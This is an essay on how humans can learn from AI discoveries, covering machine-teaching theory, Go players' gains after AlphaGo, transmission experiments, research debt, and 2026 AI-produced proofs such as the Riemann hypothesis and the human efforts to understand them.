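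### What the teacher has to know about the learner

The two examples work only if the engineer believes there is a single threshold. Suppose the engineer thinks the line might trip only within some band of loads. The examples at 8 and 9 would then leave open whether it trips at 10, and the teacher would need a third example. If the engineer thinks any combination of the ten loads might trip the line, each example shows only what happens at that load, and the teacher has to show all ten. If the engineer does not consider the true rule possible, no number of examples will teach it. The teacher and the learner must therefore share a set of possible concepts. This is a large assumption when the teacher is a machine, because people may lack its concepts.

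The teacher may also need to know how the learner draws conclusions from examples. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with a learner estimating the slope of a line through the origin, where the true slope is 1. A learner who takes data at face value needs only the point (1, 1). A cautious learner, who pulls every estimate towards zero, might conclude from the same point that the slope is ½. To correct for this, the teacher would have to show the point (1, 2), which isn't on the line. But the first learner would conclude from that point that the slope is 2, and an even more cautious one might get ⅔. Zhu and colleagues note that false examples may raise ethical questions in education. They would also be useless in a textbook, because its readers differ in how cautious they are. Even with true examples, a teacher who has to show everyone the same ones usually can't teach every student perfectly,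 and has to choose between serving the average student and serving the one who does worst.

Goldman and Kearns require the examples to work for any learner whose conclusions fit them, so the teacher doesn't need to know the learner's method. Under this requirement, some very simple rules take many examples to teach. For example, a rule might disconnect the northern power line in all 100 kinds of storm, while the engineers learning it also consider 100 other rules possible, each with an exception for a different kind of storm. A teacher can convey any of the rules with an exception by showing just the exception, but has to show all 100 kinds of storm to convey the rule without exceptions.

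Human students don't usually need this, because they assume that a teacher would have mentioned any exceptions. *Recursive teaching* makes that assumption part of the theory. As *A Note on Hardness of Computing Recursive Teaching Dimension* (2023) explains for a similar set of concepts, the teacher deals first with the concepts that one example can identify. That leaves only the rule without exceptions, which needs no examples. But a student who learns from what the teacher leaves out has to trust that the teacher is honest and knows the exceptions. If an explanation leaves out the rare storm in which a grid rule behaves differently, its readers will reasonably conclude that the rule has no exceptions.

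Experiments with people suggest that the match between teacher and learner can matter as much as the teacher's accuracy. In *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching* (2024), Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues had programs teach 480 people to sort items on a grid. The program and the person saw the same items arranged differently, and the program revealed the category of one item from each group. People tended to learn more when the two arrangements were alike. A teacher that made no errors but had an arrangement quite unlike the student's (0.3 on a similarity scale) produced about the same results as one that got 40% of the categories wrong but had a similar arrangement (0.8). The researchers varied the error rate in the later analysis, and each lesson was a single round of examples.

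The relationship was less clear when the categories were columns of the grid. Several people sorted the items into tile-like patterns instead, so the researchers think people strongly expected not to find columns, even though columns are a simple arrangement.

Sucholutsky and colleagues also simulated classes. A teacher that adapted its examples to one student did very well, but the benefit fell rapidly as the class grew, then levelled off. People will therefore probably learn less efficiently from a common curriculum than from a private tutor, though they can compare notes more easily.

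### Go after AlphaGo

In Go, researchers can observe how a whole profession learns from machines without a designed curriculum. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021, drawn from the first 60 moves of each game. They had KataGo, a program much stronger than any person, choose its own move in each position and estimate the chance of winning after its move and after the player's. The quality score of the player's move is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If the chance of winning is 54% after KataGo's move and 51% after the player's, the player's move scores 97.

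The quality of play hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 and other superhuman programs appeared over the following year. Players also became more original. The first move in each game to produce a sequence not found in earlier records had been coming later and later, as it must when the stock of recorded games grows, but after 2016 it began to come earlier.

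A regression connects the two changes. Before the superhuman programs, novel moves scored about 0.61 points lower than familiar ones made by the same professional player at the same stage of the game. Afterwards, familiar moves improved by about 0.60 points and novel ones by about 1.11, leaving novel moves only about 0.09 points behind.

This doesn't yet show that the players understood anything. They could have memorised the programs' favourite openings, which would have been new to the human record and also very good. Shin and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways:

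- About 60% of human moves differed from KataGo's choice. The quality of these moves rose too, although nobody could have copied them from its first choice.
- By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence with no precedent in the records. Players nevertheless improved between moves 21 and 50, where memorised openings should be of little use.
- Players also improved in their replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's preferred line.
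- The researchers added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the record, as if these games had come before 2016, so that copied moves would no longer count as novel. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

They conclude that memorisation can't be the whole explanation. The improvement after move 20 is the most persuasive evidence, because it looks like the fourth degree of understanding, the ability to extend an idea to a new case. The test on moves that differ from KataGo's is weaker, since a player might have memorised a program's second choice or another program's first choice. None of the tests shows whether players could say why the new moves work.

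There was also no comparison group of professionals without access to the programs, so the case for AI as the cause rests on timing. That evidence is unusually good, since results were flat for 66 years and then jumped. But AlphaGo's published games and the programs that players could use at home arrived within about a year of each other, so it is hard to tell which of them players learned from, and this matters for designing a curriculum. The main results are also averages over all professionals, so they don't show whether the young, the strong or those with the best software gained most.

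Matthew Carter says that chess players study engine lines extensively and that today's top grandmasters are stronger than any earlier generation. He gives no measurements, and chess players have also gained from larger databases and stronger opponents online. Go is better evidence because superhuman play arrived suddenly.

In both games, professionals had excellent conditions for teaching themselves. They could get a program's analysis of any position immediately, and they had strong reasons to study and years of training to build on. Most importantly, they knew from tournament results that the programs' ideas were worth learning.

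### Passing a discovery down the generations

The Go study measured what one generation of experts did while they still had access to the machines. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Levin Brinkmann and colleagues tested whether a machine's idea would survive among people after the machine was gone. They gave 1,155 people a puzzle in which a player makes ten moves through a network of 12 points. Each move wins or loses points, and the player sees only the moves available from the current position.

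The obvious strategy, taking the largest gain on offer, earns at most 2,000 points. A player who accepts three early losses of 50 points reaches a region where every move earns 400, and seven such moves bring the total to 2,650. People dislike taking losses and rarely find this strategy. A small neural network that also saw only the next available moves found it after about five minutes of training.

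The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half the populations, three of the first eight players were copies of the trained program. All other players were human. From the second generation on, each player saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. The learner watched that player's solution to each of four puzzles, repeated it and then tried the puzzle alone. The learner then solved four new puzzles, and these solutions became the lessons for the next generation. Players knew that some earlier players might be machines but not which ones.

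In the all-human populations, one person out of 600 discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the populations that had started with machines, 90% of the second generation chose a machine to learn from. In all 15 of these populations, at least one person in that generation learned the strategy, and it survived to the end in nine.

Over the four generations that could learn from others, people in the mixed populations scored about 309 points more per puzzle than people in the all-human ones. The advantage was about 405 points in the first of these generations and 229 in the last. The margins of error are wide, but a good part of the benefit seems to have disappeared after four handovers, each only minutes long.

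In each generation of the mixed populations, 30% to 50% of people wrote that one should accept losses on purpose, so a fair number understood the idea and were not just copying moves. They knew that the next generation would not see these notes. Learners had to work out the idea from the moves alone, and it would probably have survived more often if people had been allowed to explain it.

Having eight players in each generation also protected the strategy. If each learner has a 40% chance of picking it up, a chain with one person per generation would pass it through four handovers less than 3% of the time. With eight learners per generation, all studying someone who has mastered it, the chance that at least one learns it at every handover is about 93%. The real populations did worse than this idealised calculation, partly because a learner sees only some of the earlier players and may choose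 badly. But the comparison shows why a discovery can last longer when many people know it moderately well than when a single expert knows it perfectly.

Brinkmann and colleagues argue that a machine's strategy can change human culture only if people can learn it, can recognise that it is better, and would find it hard to discover themselves. If it were easy to discover, they would already have it. A simulation supports the second condition. Adding machines to the first generation helped simulated people keep hard-to-discover strategies when they learned from the best performer of the previous generation, but the machines' contribution was lost when they learned from somebody picked at random.

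The researchers designed the puzzle to avoid two problems from their pilot studies, so nine out of 15 is not an estimate of how often machine discoveries survive in general. In the pilots, people found simple strategies without help, and strategies that needed long, exact sequences were too hard to pass on. The winning idea also fits into one sentence, and its advantage shows up in the score within minutes. By contrast, a new treatment for a chronic disease might take a decade to prove better, and during that time doctors would have to choose whom to learn from many times without a score to guide them.

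### Research debt

The players in that experiment could learn only from demonstrations. Scientists have papers and textbooks, but these are often poor. Chris Olah and Shan Carter argue in *Research Debt* (2017) that research fields build up a debt by publishing results without digesting them. They compare learning a subject to climbing a mountain onto which each generation piles more stones. People take pride in the climb, but most of the effort is unnecessary, because somebody could have built a staircase.

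They use the term *interpretive labour* for the effort of getting an idea from one mind to another. The writer can do more of this work or leave it to the readers. If the writer spends *a* hours and each of *N* readers spends *b* hours, the total is *a* + *bN*, so with many readers it is worth spending a lot of time on the explanation. In the grid example, 20 engineers studied a text for two weeks each, or 40 working weeks in all. If the writer had spent four more weeks on the text and halved the study time, the panel alone would have saved 20 working weeks, and 2,000 engineers would save 2,000 weeks.

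Researchers still tend not to do this work. Olah and Shan Carter mainly blame a lack of career paths, training and credit, rather than a desire to look clever. These are lacking because colleagues don't count an explanation as a research contribution. Olah and Carter also argue that a good explanation often transforms an idea rather than just polishing it, with a new notation or a better abstraction, and that this can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery. A field therefore can't hand the job to people who don't know the subject, or leave it all to one textbook author.

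Olah and colleagues started the web journal Distill as a remedy. Topos Institute's *Distilling Research at Scale* (2025) says that machine learning particularly needed one because the field was producing new systems and methods rapidly and had no authoritative sources. AI discovery would put other fields in the same position, and confusing results would be harder to clarify. When a person publishes a confusing paper, they usually understand the idea better than the paper conveys it, and colleagues can ask them. There may be no one to ask about a result that a machine found and nobody has studied.

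A language model could write first drafts, which would make the *a* in the formula much smaller. This would help most where somebody already understands the idea clearly and the work is mainly writing. If Olah and Shan Carter are right that the hard part is finding a better form for the idea, generated drafts will do little to reduce the debt, and might add to it by giving people more to read.

### From an archive to a course

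Matthew Carter proposes archives of machine findings. He sees partial precedents in preprint servers and in databases such as UniProt, which catalogues proteins, but nothing that yet matches the scale and speed of AI-driven science. Such databases also store findings without arranging them for a learner. The professional Go players had to work out their own course of study.

Suppose the grid laboratory's archive now holds 400 rules that no engineer has studied. To arrange them into a course, someone first has to decide what to leave out. *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (2013) treats the choice of examples as a balance between the learner's remaining errors and the teacher's effort, and in one of its cases the best decision is not to teach at all. Many of the 400 rules will be minor variations on others, and some will prevent too few blackouts to be worth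 a week of study. If the editors find 25 ideas that recur throughout the rest, the course should teach those ideas and use the rules as examples.

The ideas then need an order. One idea is a prerequisite for another if people learn the second faster after learning the first. To test this, half of a group studies idea A and then idea B, while the other half spends the same total time on B alone. But 25 ideas make 600 ordered pairs, and with 40 engineers for each test, the laboratory would need 24,000 participants. The editors would have to guess most of the order and test only the prerequisites they were unsure about.

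Course designers could test the course on AI students, which are cheap to run and don't get tired, but an order of topics that suits a neural network may not suit an engineer. Theorists of machine teaching also worry about *collusion*, in which the teacher and the learner share a code, so the choice of example gives away the answer without teaching anything. Two AI systems trained on similar data might unintentionally share something like a code. People, who lack that code, would then find the course difficult without knowing why.

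Some of the steps in the course may not exist yet. According to theories of cultural evolution, people reach certain solutions only by way of simpler ones, and Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that machines might get around this limit. A system that jumps from rules with six conditions to rules with 30 leaves out everything the engineers would have discovered in between. The laboratory might have to ask the system for rules with ten or 15 conditions, which are worse than the best ones and useful only for teaching. A search that keeps only its best results would have discarded these intermediate rules, so a laboratory that wants to teach its discoveries should also keep a record of the search.

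The learner needs examples of each idea. For the threshold on a line, these could include two nearly identical storms, only one of which makes the rule disconnect the line. Such a pair shows exactly where the rule's output changes, but it makes a poor first lesson because a beginner can't tell which of the storms' many features matter. Zhu and colleagues report that some simple learning programs have much better guarantees of learning quickly if they are given clear cases before borderline ones. A sensible course would begin with storms in which the answer is obvious, move on to close pairs, and state the known exceptions so that learners don't assume there are none. It would also schedule reviews of old ideas, since people forget.

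Engineers would still have to want to take the course. The Go players and the people in the network experiment could see that the machines were winning. But grid engineers rarely see blackouts, and a better rule may help only in a storm that comes once in ten years. Before they study anything, the engineers could test their own rules against the machine's on the same simulated storms.

Whoever writes a course also needs a reason to write it well. In the network experiment, a player's bonus depended partly on the scores of the people who later learned from that player. Research funders could similarly pay course writers according to how well their readers handle new cases a year later.

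## Mathematics in 2026: proofs that came before understanding

Somebody has to understand a discovery before they can build a course around it. In 2026 AI systems proved major theorems with proofs that programs could verify but nobody yet understood. Understanding AI dates the start of this run of proofs to 20 May, when OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a fairly well-known problem. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude, the company's AI model, and did not fully understand.

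The Riemann hypothesis was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function,

$$\zeta(s)=1+\frac{1}{2^s}+\frac{1}{3^s}+\frac{1}{4^s}+\cdots$$

which mathematicians extend to complex numbers *s* where this sum no longer works. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function can be zero only where the real part of *s* lies between 0 and 1. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that the real part of all these zeros is exactly ½, which puts them on a single "critical line". Their positions determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. If no zero has a real part above θ, the standard estimate of the number of primes up to *x* is wrong by at most about *x*^θ, ignoring slowly growing factors. For primes up to 10⁸⁰, the Riemann hypothesis therefore limits the error to about 10⁴⁰.

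### A result that people took up quickly

Claude had already tried and failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis in the summer, but the attempt produced a proof that more than two thirds of the zeros are on the critical line and are simple, meaning not repeated. According to Anthropic, Claude wrote the result up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman worked out what was new in it, and Claude and another staff member produced a formal proof.

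Youness Lamzouri, a number theorist at the University of Lorraine, spent two hours in August on a paper by Claude about a related problem and gave up. He told Live Science that there was something in it, but that it was too complicated and not human. Yet *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) cites a September preprint by Lamzouri with a new proof of the two-thirds result, and an October preprint by Knausgård that raises the proportion to 67.35%.

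People therefore went from an unreadable paper to a second proof in about a month, and to a slightly stronger theorem a month after that. Lamzouri may not have learned Claude's argument at all, since an expert who knows a result is true can sometimes find another proof. AI may also have helped with one or both papers. Still, this is the most encouraging sequence of the year, and specialists had worked on the problem for decades.

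### September: the Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether a smooth flow can break down in finite time, one of its seven Millennium Prize problems. In September OpenAI announced that its AI had found such a breakdown in a fluid pushed by a smooth outside force, a version of the problem that the prize rules allow.

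NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours. They generated around 130 billion tokens, the units of text a model produces, costing perhaps $6–10 million at OpenAI's public prices. The result was a 166-page manuscript and a formal proof in a language called Lean. The Lean code compiled, and mathematicians generally accept that the theorem is true.

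They were much less happy with the manuscript. James Maynard of Oxford, a Fields medalist, said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, complained that it doesn't separate the important parts from the routine ones or show how the idea connects with other work. He thinks it could help the field after serious rewriting. Outside mathematics, a better grasp of why the equations break down might lead to better models of turbulence and aircraft lift.

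The idea of using an outside force came from people, and Scientific American credits it to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University were using AI tools to pursue the same approach when OpenAI heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems and started its own effort. Buckmaster believes that OpenAI knew more about their work than it admitted, and OpenAI denies having used their prompts or proofs. Buckmaster says the episode forced him to publish preliminary results before they were well written, though he thinks the introduction has all the key ideas. Without the race, there might have been one good paper instead of two that are hard to read. On 20 November he and Alpöge announced a stronger result, but the Riemann proof overshadowed it the same day.

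### October: hundreds of results at once

In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from a model it had not made public. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Understanding AI counts 706 significant results, while Quanta Magazine counts 377, perhaps because several manuscripts can concern the same theorem. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta as reporting that most of the 377 came from a single prompt.

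The release included a quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis in which no zero has a real part above some fixed number less than 1. The title of one OpenAI preprint gives this number as ⅞. For primes up to 10⁸⁰, this limits the error to about 10⁷⁰, which is far worse than 10⁴⁰ but still a great advance.

Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University thought OpenAI's quasi-Riemann papers were horribly written and said that any mathematics journal would reject them outright. A few weeks later he said he had condensed the argument of one 49-page paper to half a page. The Brazilian magazine Superinteressante reports both remarks in *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* ("Why mathematicians still can't read the Riemann proof"). The half page is presumably for specialists, who can fill in standard steps, but such a large reduction still suggests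 that the idea was fairly simple and that the writing had obscured it. In November another paper, *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using $\mathbb Q[i]$* (2026), reached a result of this kind using the Gaussian numbers, which extend the ordinary fractions by the square root of −1.

### The Riemann proof and how people checked it

Alpöge announced the Riemann proof on 20 November in a four-page statement on his website. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), he began working on it in earnest with Claude on 6 October, had the main breakthrough on 15 November and reached the proof a day later. The proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends the claim to a larger family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. He published it as 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, without a paper.

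His statement mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, and many newspapers repeated the figure. Three days later he said it was a joke. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes his explanation that he found large numbers funny, had not wanted to attach a "slop writeup" to this problem and couldn't produce anything readable anyway. He also conceded that the Lean was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles", so the number of lines is a poor measure of the proof's difficulty. People have understood the mathematics of Fermat's Last Theorem since the 1990s, yet Claude's formal proof of it also ran to some fourteen million lines, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026).

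A program that accepts a proof has confirmed only that the code establishes the statement written in it. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had listed four questions about a week before the announcement, and Torres reports that the checkers answered all of them:

- Does the formal statement mean the same as the Riemann hypothesis?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove that statement, and not some other?
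- Does it rely on a bug in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step?

The first was easier because experts had already reviewed a definition of the hypothesis in Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all the files and ran checkers written independently of Lean. One accepted the proof in about 28 minutes and another in just over three. A third hit its step limit on five files, then passed them when he raised it. He found that the proof assumed nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

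On 21 November the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib declared full confidence in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that several checkers are better than one because a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be in another. One day after the announcement, people knew that the hypothesis was true but had almost no idea why.

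### The idea behind the proof

The proof derives from a much simpler one that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969. It dealt with a version of the hypothesis for function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's method bounds the number of points of a certain kind by building a polynomial that is zero many times over at each one. If a polynomial of degree *d* isn't identically zero and vanishes *m* times at each of *N* points, then *mN* can't exceed *d*, so *N* is at most *d*/*m*. For example, if the degree is 100 and the polynomial vanishes ten times at each point, there are at most ten points.

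Derivatives reveal how many times a polynomial vanishes at a point, but whole numbers have no derivatives. The nearest equivalent is divisibility by a high power. Suppose a whole number *A* is not zero and is divisible by the *m*th power of every prime in some set *S*. Then *A* must be at least as large as the product of those powers, which means that

$$m\sum_{p\in S}\log p\;\le\;\log|A|$$

For instance, if *A* is below 10³⁰ and *m* is 5, the primes in *S* multiply to less than a million, so at most two of them can be above 100. A number that is highly divisible but not very large therefore limits how many primes *S* can contain. The objects in the proof are far more complicated than those in this toy version, but Root.cz reports that the tension between high divisibility and limited size is one of the central ideas in Michael Rubinstein's account of the proof. Rubinstein, a number theorist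 at the University of Waterloo, finds that the argument links the primes to elliptic curves and theta functions.

Alpöge had found a way to imitate Stepanov's repeated zeros in a simple setting, which led him and Claude to try a chain of *theta lifts*. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function into another with different symmetries. Each lift in the chain plays the role of one more repetition of a zero. The chain is meant to control the *von Mangoldt sum*, which adds log *p* for every power of a prime *p* up to *X*. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to saying that this sum never differs from *X* by much more than √*X*. Claude worked out that the chain had to be √*X* lifts long, or about 1,000 lifts when *X* is a million. In the statement, quoted at length in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge expected this line to make other mathematicians fall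 out of their chairs.

The divisibility argument gives only an upper limit on the primes, but the hypothesis limits the error in both directions. In *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, the Berkeley mathematician Olga Holtz (2026) shows how an upper limit can be enough. She derives the hypothesis from an upper limit on a sum over *inert* primes, which are primes that stay prime in a larger number system. (If we add the square root of −1 to the whole numbers, 3 stays prime but 5 factors into (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*).) She samples the sum only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. The limit is about *T*², which is again a square root, this time of *T*⁴, the largest fourth power in the sample. MeteoWeb (2026) explains that a single zero off the critical line would make the sum swing above this limit, so if the sum stays below it, there can be no such zero.

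Someone still has to prove that the sum stays below it. Holtz states in the abstract that the note does not derive this remaining arithmetic bound, so readers have to go back to the Lean code and its long chain of theta lifts for the proof.

### From 17 million lines to six pages

People started shortening and explaining the proof within two days, nearly always with AI.

| Date | Who | What they produced | What was still missing |
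|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November | Alpöge and Claude | 17.4 million lines of Lean | Any readable account |
| 22 November | Rubinstein, with Claude, Codex and Gemini | Second version of a guide, 265 pages | Proofs of 13 hypotheses used in a central step |
| 25 November | Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, with Claude | Lean versions of about 300,000 and 76,000 lines | An account in ordinary mathematics |
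| End of November | The rh-lean-roadmap project; Bartosz Naskręcki; both with much AI | Expositions of 1,687 and 1,155 pages | A full independent review by people |
| 2 December | Holtz, reportedly with ChatGPT | A six-page note | The central arithmetic bound |

Sernau's shorter version has 99.6% fewer lines than Alpöge's code. At a line a second for eight hours a day, reading Alpöge's code would take about 20 months and reading the shorter version less than three days, though nobody could follow Lean that fast. Sernau's group wrote the 300,000-line version to be easier to read, and it is four times as long as the shorter one, so shortening a proof doesn't necessarily make it clearer.

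Lean made this work much safer. Techno-Science (2026) points out that researchers can automatically check that a simplification hasn't broken the proof. Rubinstein finished testing the compact version on 26 November and found no errors. But many readers will rely on 1,687 pages of prose, written largely by AI, and no program can certify that this prose gives the right reason for each step.

A group at the University of Zagreb also used AI to turn the proof into an article. Its leader, Siniša Slijepčević, told srednja.hr (*Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*) that theirs was apparently the first written account of the whole proof, and that its logical structure was much easier to understand than the code's. He said the work took a great deal of AI, tools the group had built themselves, and "some understanding" of the relevant mathematics.

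All this happened faster than experts had predicted. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected the distillation to take years. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London told WIRED, in *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*, that mathematicians could probably get the proof below 10,000 pages, and perhaps below 1,000. Within two weeks, the expositions were close to 1,000 pages. But Saha meant a proof that people could read and understand, and nobody has shown that these texts meet that standard.

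### How well anyone understands the proof

On 21 November, mathematicians reached the first of the four degrees of understanding set out earlier, knowing that the result is true. They could then use the theorem without knowing how its proof works. Neroli (2026), in *On the Fujii conjectures*, uses the hypothesis for one L-function to prove one conjecture about primes and disprove another. The hypothesis for that L-function is also equivalent to Chebyshev's 1853 claim that, when primes are suitably weighted, those that leave remainder 3 on division by 4 outweigh those that leave remainder 1. *Sharp tails for arguments of Dirichlet $L$-functions* (2026) cites the Lean code itself as the source of its theorem.

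With the long expositions, a very patient specialist can reach the second degree, following each step. The third, grasping why the result holds, has been partly reached. Rubinstein has set out the basic argument in 15 steps, and Holtz has explained why an upper limit is enough. An expert can now say roughly what contradiction the proof exploits. The hardest part to explain is still how the chain of theta lifts produces the bound, and most of the new mathematics seems to be there.

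Extending the method would be evidence of the fourth degree. On 29 November Axiom Math announced that it had done this for the zeta functions of two large classes of number systems. According to Root.cz, an independent check found that the formal proof compiles but relies on three outside theorems as axioms, and someone still has to confirm that those are stated correctly. If an AI system found the extension, the machine frontier has moved again, possibly without any advance in the human-legible frontier.

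Alpöge can't simply explain the proof to others. He writes that he guided the work to the right setting and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes a footnote in which he admits that he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his account of them, taken from a machine-written summary, might make no sense. He intends to learn the argument and write it up properly. Brian Conrad of Stanford told the New York Times that releasing the proof without fully understanding it was outrageous.

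A strict legibility cap would have kept the proof private until some panel understood it, in line with Conrad's view. But Rubinstein, Naskręcki, Holtz and the Zagreb group could work on it only because the code was public. If it had been private, Anthropic would have had to assemble its own panel and would probably have learned more slowly. A theorem can do little harm by being known, so a better rule might be to publish the proof and cap only what people or machines may do with it. It would be reckless to apply the same rule to instructions for making a dangerous molecule.

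### A rival proof written for people

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page manuscript in which Alessandro Masullo, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, also claims to prove the generalized hypothesis. Vakil said that Masullo had written it without AI and that Conrad had spent months examining it.

Masullo's paper is much less established than Alpöge's proof. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, reports that Masullo considered the paper incomplete, with gaps in its logic, but released it because of Alpöge's announcement. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems. Many specialists prefer to wait because an earlier attempt by Masullo failed. Members of the Lean community have begun discussing how to formalise the manuscript.

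At first, everyone could be sure that Alpöge's proof was correct, but nobody could learn from it. Masullo's proof may be wrong, but Masullo knows what each part is for and wrote it for other mathematicians to read. Even if its gaps can't be filled, some of its ideas may still be useful, as the ideas in failed proofs often are.

### What mathematicians disagree about

On 11 September, after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields medallists published a declaration called "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". By 16 September it had more than 7,200 signatures. It argues that the purpose of mathematics is to understand things and pass that understanding on, and that AI companies racing to solve open problems may damage the community that those problems come from. The declaration objects to rushed announcements and unclear credit, and warns that AI may produce mathematics faster than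 people can check and understand it. Maynard, who signed, said the Navier–Stokes problem had never been only about getting the answer. Tim Gowers, also a Fields medallist, declined to sign and gave his reasons on his blog.

In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but thinks the medallists' objections will look weaker over time. Mathematicians already use theorems they haven't fully understood, such as the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof takes up thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. He regards machine proofs as another tool, and compares losing old problems to losing the skill of finding longitude, which nobody mourns now that we have satellite navigation.

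Nguyen is right that people can use what they don't understand, as Neroli's paper shows. But engineers understand satellite navigation even though its users don't, and somebody understood each part of the classification when they wrote it. On 20 November, no group of people collectively understood the Riemann proof. Knowing that the theorem was true also added less than it might seem, because mathematicians had assumed it for decades. As The Algorithmic Bridge observes, the main immediate consequence is that many proofs can drop the words "if the Riemann hypothesis is true". Most of the benefit was always going to come from the method of proof, unlike with a drug, where most of the benefit comes from knowing that it works.

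The other reply is by M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, who accepts the distinction between results and understanding but finds the declaration naive. He argues that companies were never likely to share mathematicians' aims, and that universities have spent decades rewarding people for the number of papers they publish, so it would be strange to blame machines for producing papers efficiently. He wanted the medallists to call for changes in what the profession rewards. He also questions the assumption that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems while its other weaknesses remain. The work that followed in November gives this doubt some support, since Claude helped shorten its own proof within five days.

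A mathematician who spends months on a proof learns which approaches fail and which steps matter, and some of this knowledge comes through in the finished paper. Terence Tao calls it the "penumbra" around a proof, and says a machine's proof can pass every check without having one. In a lecture at this year's International Congress of Mathematicians, he divided mathematical work into generating a proof, verifying it, explaining it, having the community digest it, and building it into theory and teaching. He thinks AI and Lean speed up the first two but can't do the rest by themselves.

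The Riemann proof now has a good deal of AI-assisted explanation, so Tao's distinction between the second and third stages looks less firm than it did. His last two stages are slower by nature. The Clay Mathematics Institute won't award its prize until a proof has appeared in a suitable publication, survived at least two years of scrutiny and won general acceptance.

### One famous proof and hundreds of others

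The Riemann proof is a poor guide to how quickly people will understand other machine mathematics, because very few theorems will ever get so much attention. In less than two weeks it attracted checkers, number theorists, amateur projects, a university team and at least one company. Its maker also assigned staff to simplify it.

An expert had also guided Claude for weeks, and Tao noted that there was at least a human author to consult. A result that came from one prompt has no such person to answer questions about it. Experts had also reviewed the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis long before the proof existed. For an obscure theorem, somebody has to read the formal statement and confirm that it matches the claim in the manuscript, so even the first degree of understanding takes some human work.

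Formal checking doesn't attract readers either. Another of Alpöge's proofs constructs an object that a 1996 paper had said couldn't exist. The mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid told Quanta Magazine that a formal version was making people confident of the result, but that the effort to digest the proof had "just begun".

Mathematicians are learning to read such work more efficiently. Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales starts by asking an AI system to explain the new ideas and the overall plan, then tries to fill in the details himself. Gowers had ChatGPT rewrite a wordy argument as a conventional paper. Tao used a chatbot to discuss and partly check the counterexample to the 1939 Jacobian conjecture that Alpöge and Claude found in July. These experts used AI as a tutor on mathematics that no person had taught before, a use that the trials of AI tutoring hardly covered. But these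 are only anecdotes, from people at the top of their profession who chose what to study.

The October results are a better test, because most are neither famous nor connected with a prize. A mathematician who spends a month explaining one will get little credit. Radziwiłł's half page is the clearest success so far, and it concerns the result in the release closest to the Riemann hypothesis.

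## Whether people can learn fast enough

A mathematician may need a month to explain a result that an AI system produced from a single prompt. If machine discovery keeps accelerating and human learning has a ceiling, the number of unexplained results seems bound to grow without limit.

But even if human understanding never falls more than a certain time behind discovery, the amount left to understand can grow without limit. A small model shows when this happens.

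### A model of the gap

Let *M* be the machine frontier and *H* the human-legible frontier, both as amounts of knowledge in the same unit. Suppose that people learn faster when there is more for them to learn, so that each year *H* grows by a fixed multiple *k* of the gap:

$$H' = k\,(M-H)$$

(*H*′ is the rate at which *H* grows.) The equation is an illustration, not a measured law, but economists have used the same one since the 1960s. In *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (Nelson and Phelps, 1966), *M* is the best technology that anyone knows about, *H* is the technology in use, and *k* rises with the education of the people who have to adopt it. The paper's evidence was that American farmers with more schooling took up new methods earlier, apparently because they better understood what they read in farm journals and government advice.

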